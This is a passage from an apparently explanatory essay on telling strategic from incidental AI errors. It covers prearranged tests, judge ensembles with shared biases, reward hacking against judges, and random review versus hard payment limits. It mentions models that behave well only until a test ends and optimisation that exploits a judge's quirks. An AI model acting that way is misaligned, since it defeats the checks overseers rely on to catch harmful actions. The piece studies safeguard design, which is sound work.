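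Investigators would have to name the suspected outcome in advance. Suppose a model makes errors on 20 unrelated tasks, each equally likely to help or hinder a given outcome. By chance, 15 or more of the errors will help it about 2% of the time, so someone who checked 1,000 possible outcomes afterwards would find about 20 that the errors seemed to favor. Investigators would also need control prompts with irrelevant changes, since rewording a question can shift an ordinary bias.

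A test that found no strategic errors would be weak evidence that a model has no goal, because a model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over, or err only in rare cases. A positive result would be more informative, but it wouldn't reveal where the goal came from. Tice and colleagues planted stories in the training text of small models, which made the models more inclined to choose self-serving actions. If a capable assistant learned to play a scheming AI from such stories, its goal would come from the training text, but its errors would still be strategic.

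### What does caution cost?

The strictest rule allows an action only if all eleven judges approve. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through about twice in a million cases, but a safe one gets through only 2% of the time. If they share the same bias, the rule still lets through 30% of dangerous actions. Extra caution of this kind blocks many safe actions and gives little protection against shared errors, which matter most.

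If a model's errors aren't strategic, less demanding safeguards can be enough. porby compares a long task to driving hundreds of kilometres with a map, where even 15 wrong turns do no lasting harm if the driver keeps checking the route. Models could check one another's work in the same way, provided that none of them is trying to mislead the others. He doesn't expect the errors of pure predictors to favour a particular goal, and he suggests that training a new predictor on a deceptive model's harmless outputs would usually fail to copy the deception, because the training data wouldn't contain it.

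These expectations apply to goal-agnostic predictors, and heavy reinforcement learning may produce a different kind of model. The evidence on shared errors also weakens the plan, since a second model may miss the first model's mistake.

A model's errors can have adversarial effects even if the model has no goal. Suppose a judge gives top marks to 1% of bad texts because of some quirk. If a program generates 500 bad texts and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them exploits the quirk. Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way when it rewards a model for getting high scores from a judge, and researchers call the result reward hacking. Adding judges doesn't help if they share the quirk. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), comparing judges can't by itself expose errors that all of them score well. Developers should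 therefore assume the worst case for an inherited bias wherever people or training processes search for outputs that exploit it.

Whether to treat a model's errors as adversarial also depends on how much damage one failure could do. If a model approves payments and a person reviews a random 1% of them, a recurring error will go through about 100 times before anyone sees it. At $50 each, the company loses about $5,000 and can then correct the model. If a single payment could bankrupt the company, a random review would almost certainly come too late, whether the error came from a bias or a goal. The company would need a safeguard that doesn't rely on any model's judgment, such as a payment limit in ordinary software.
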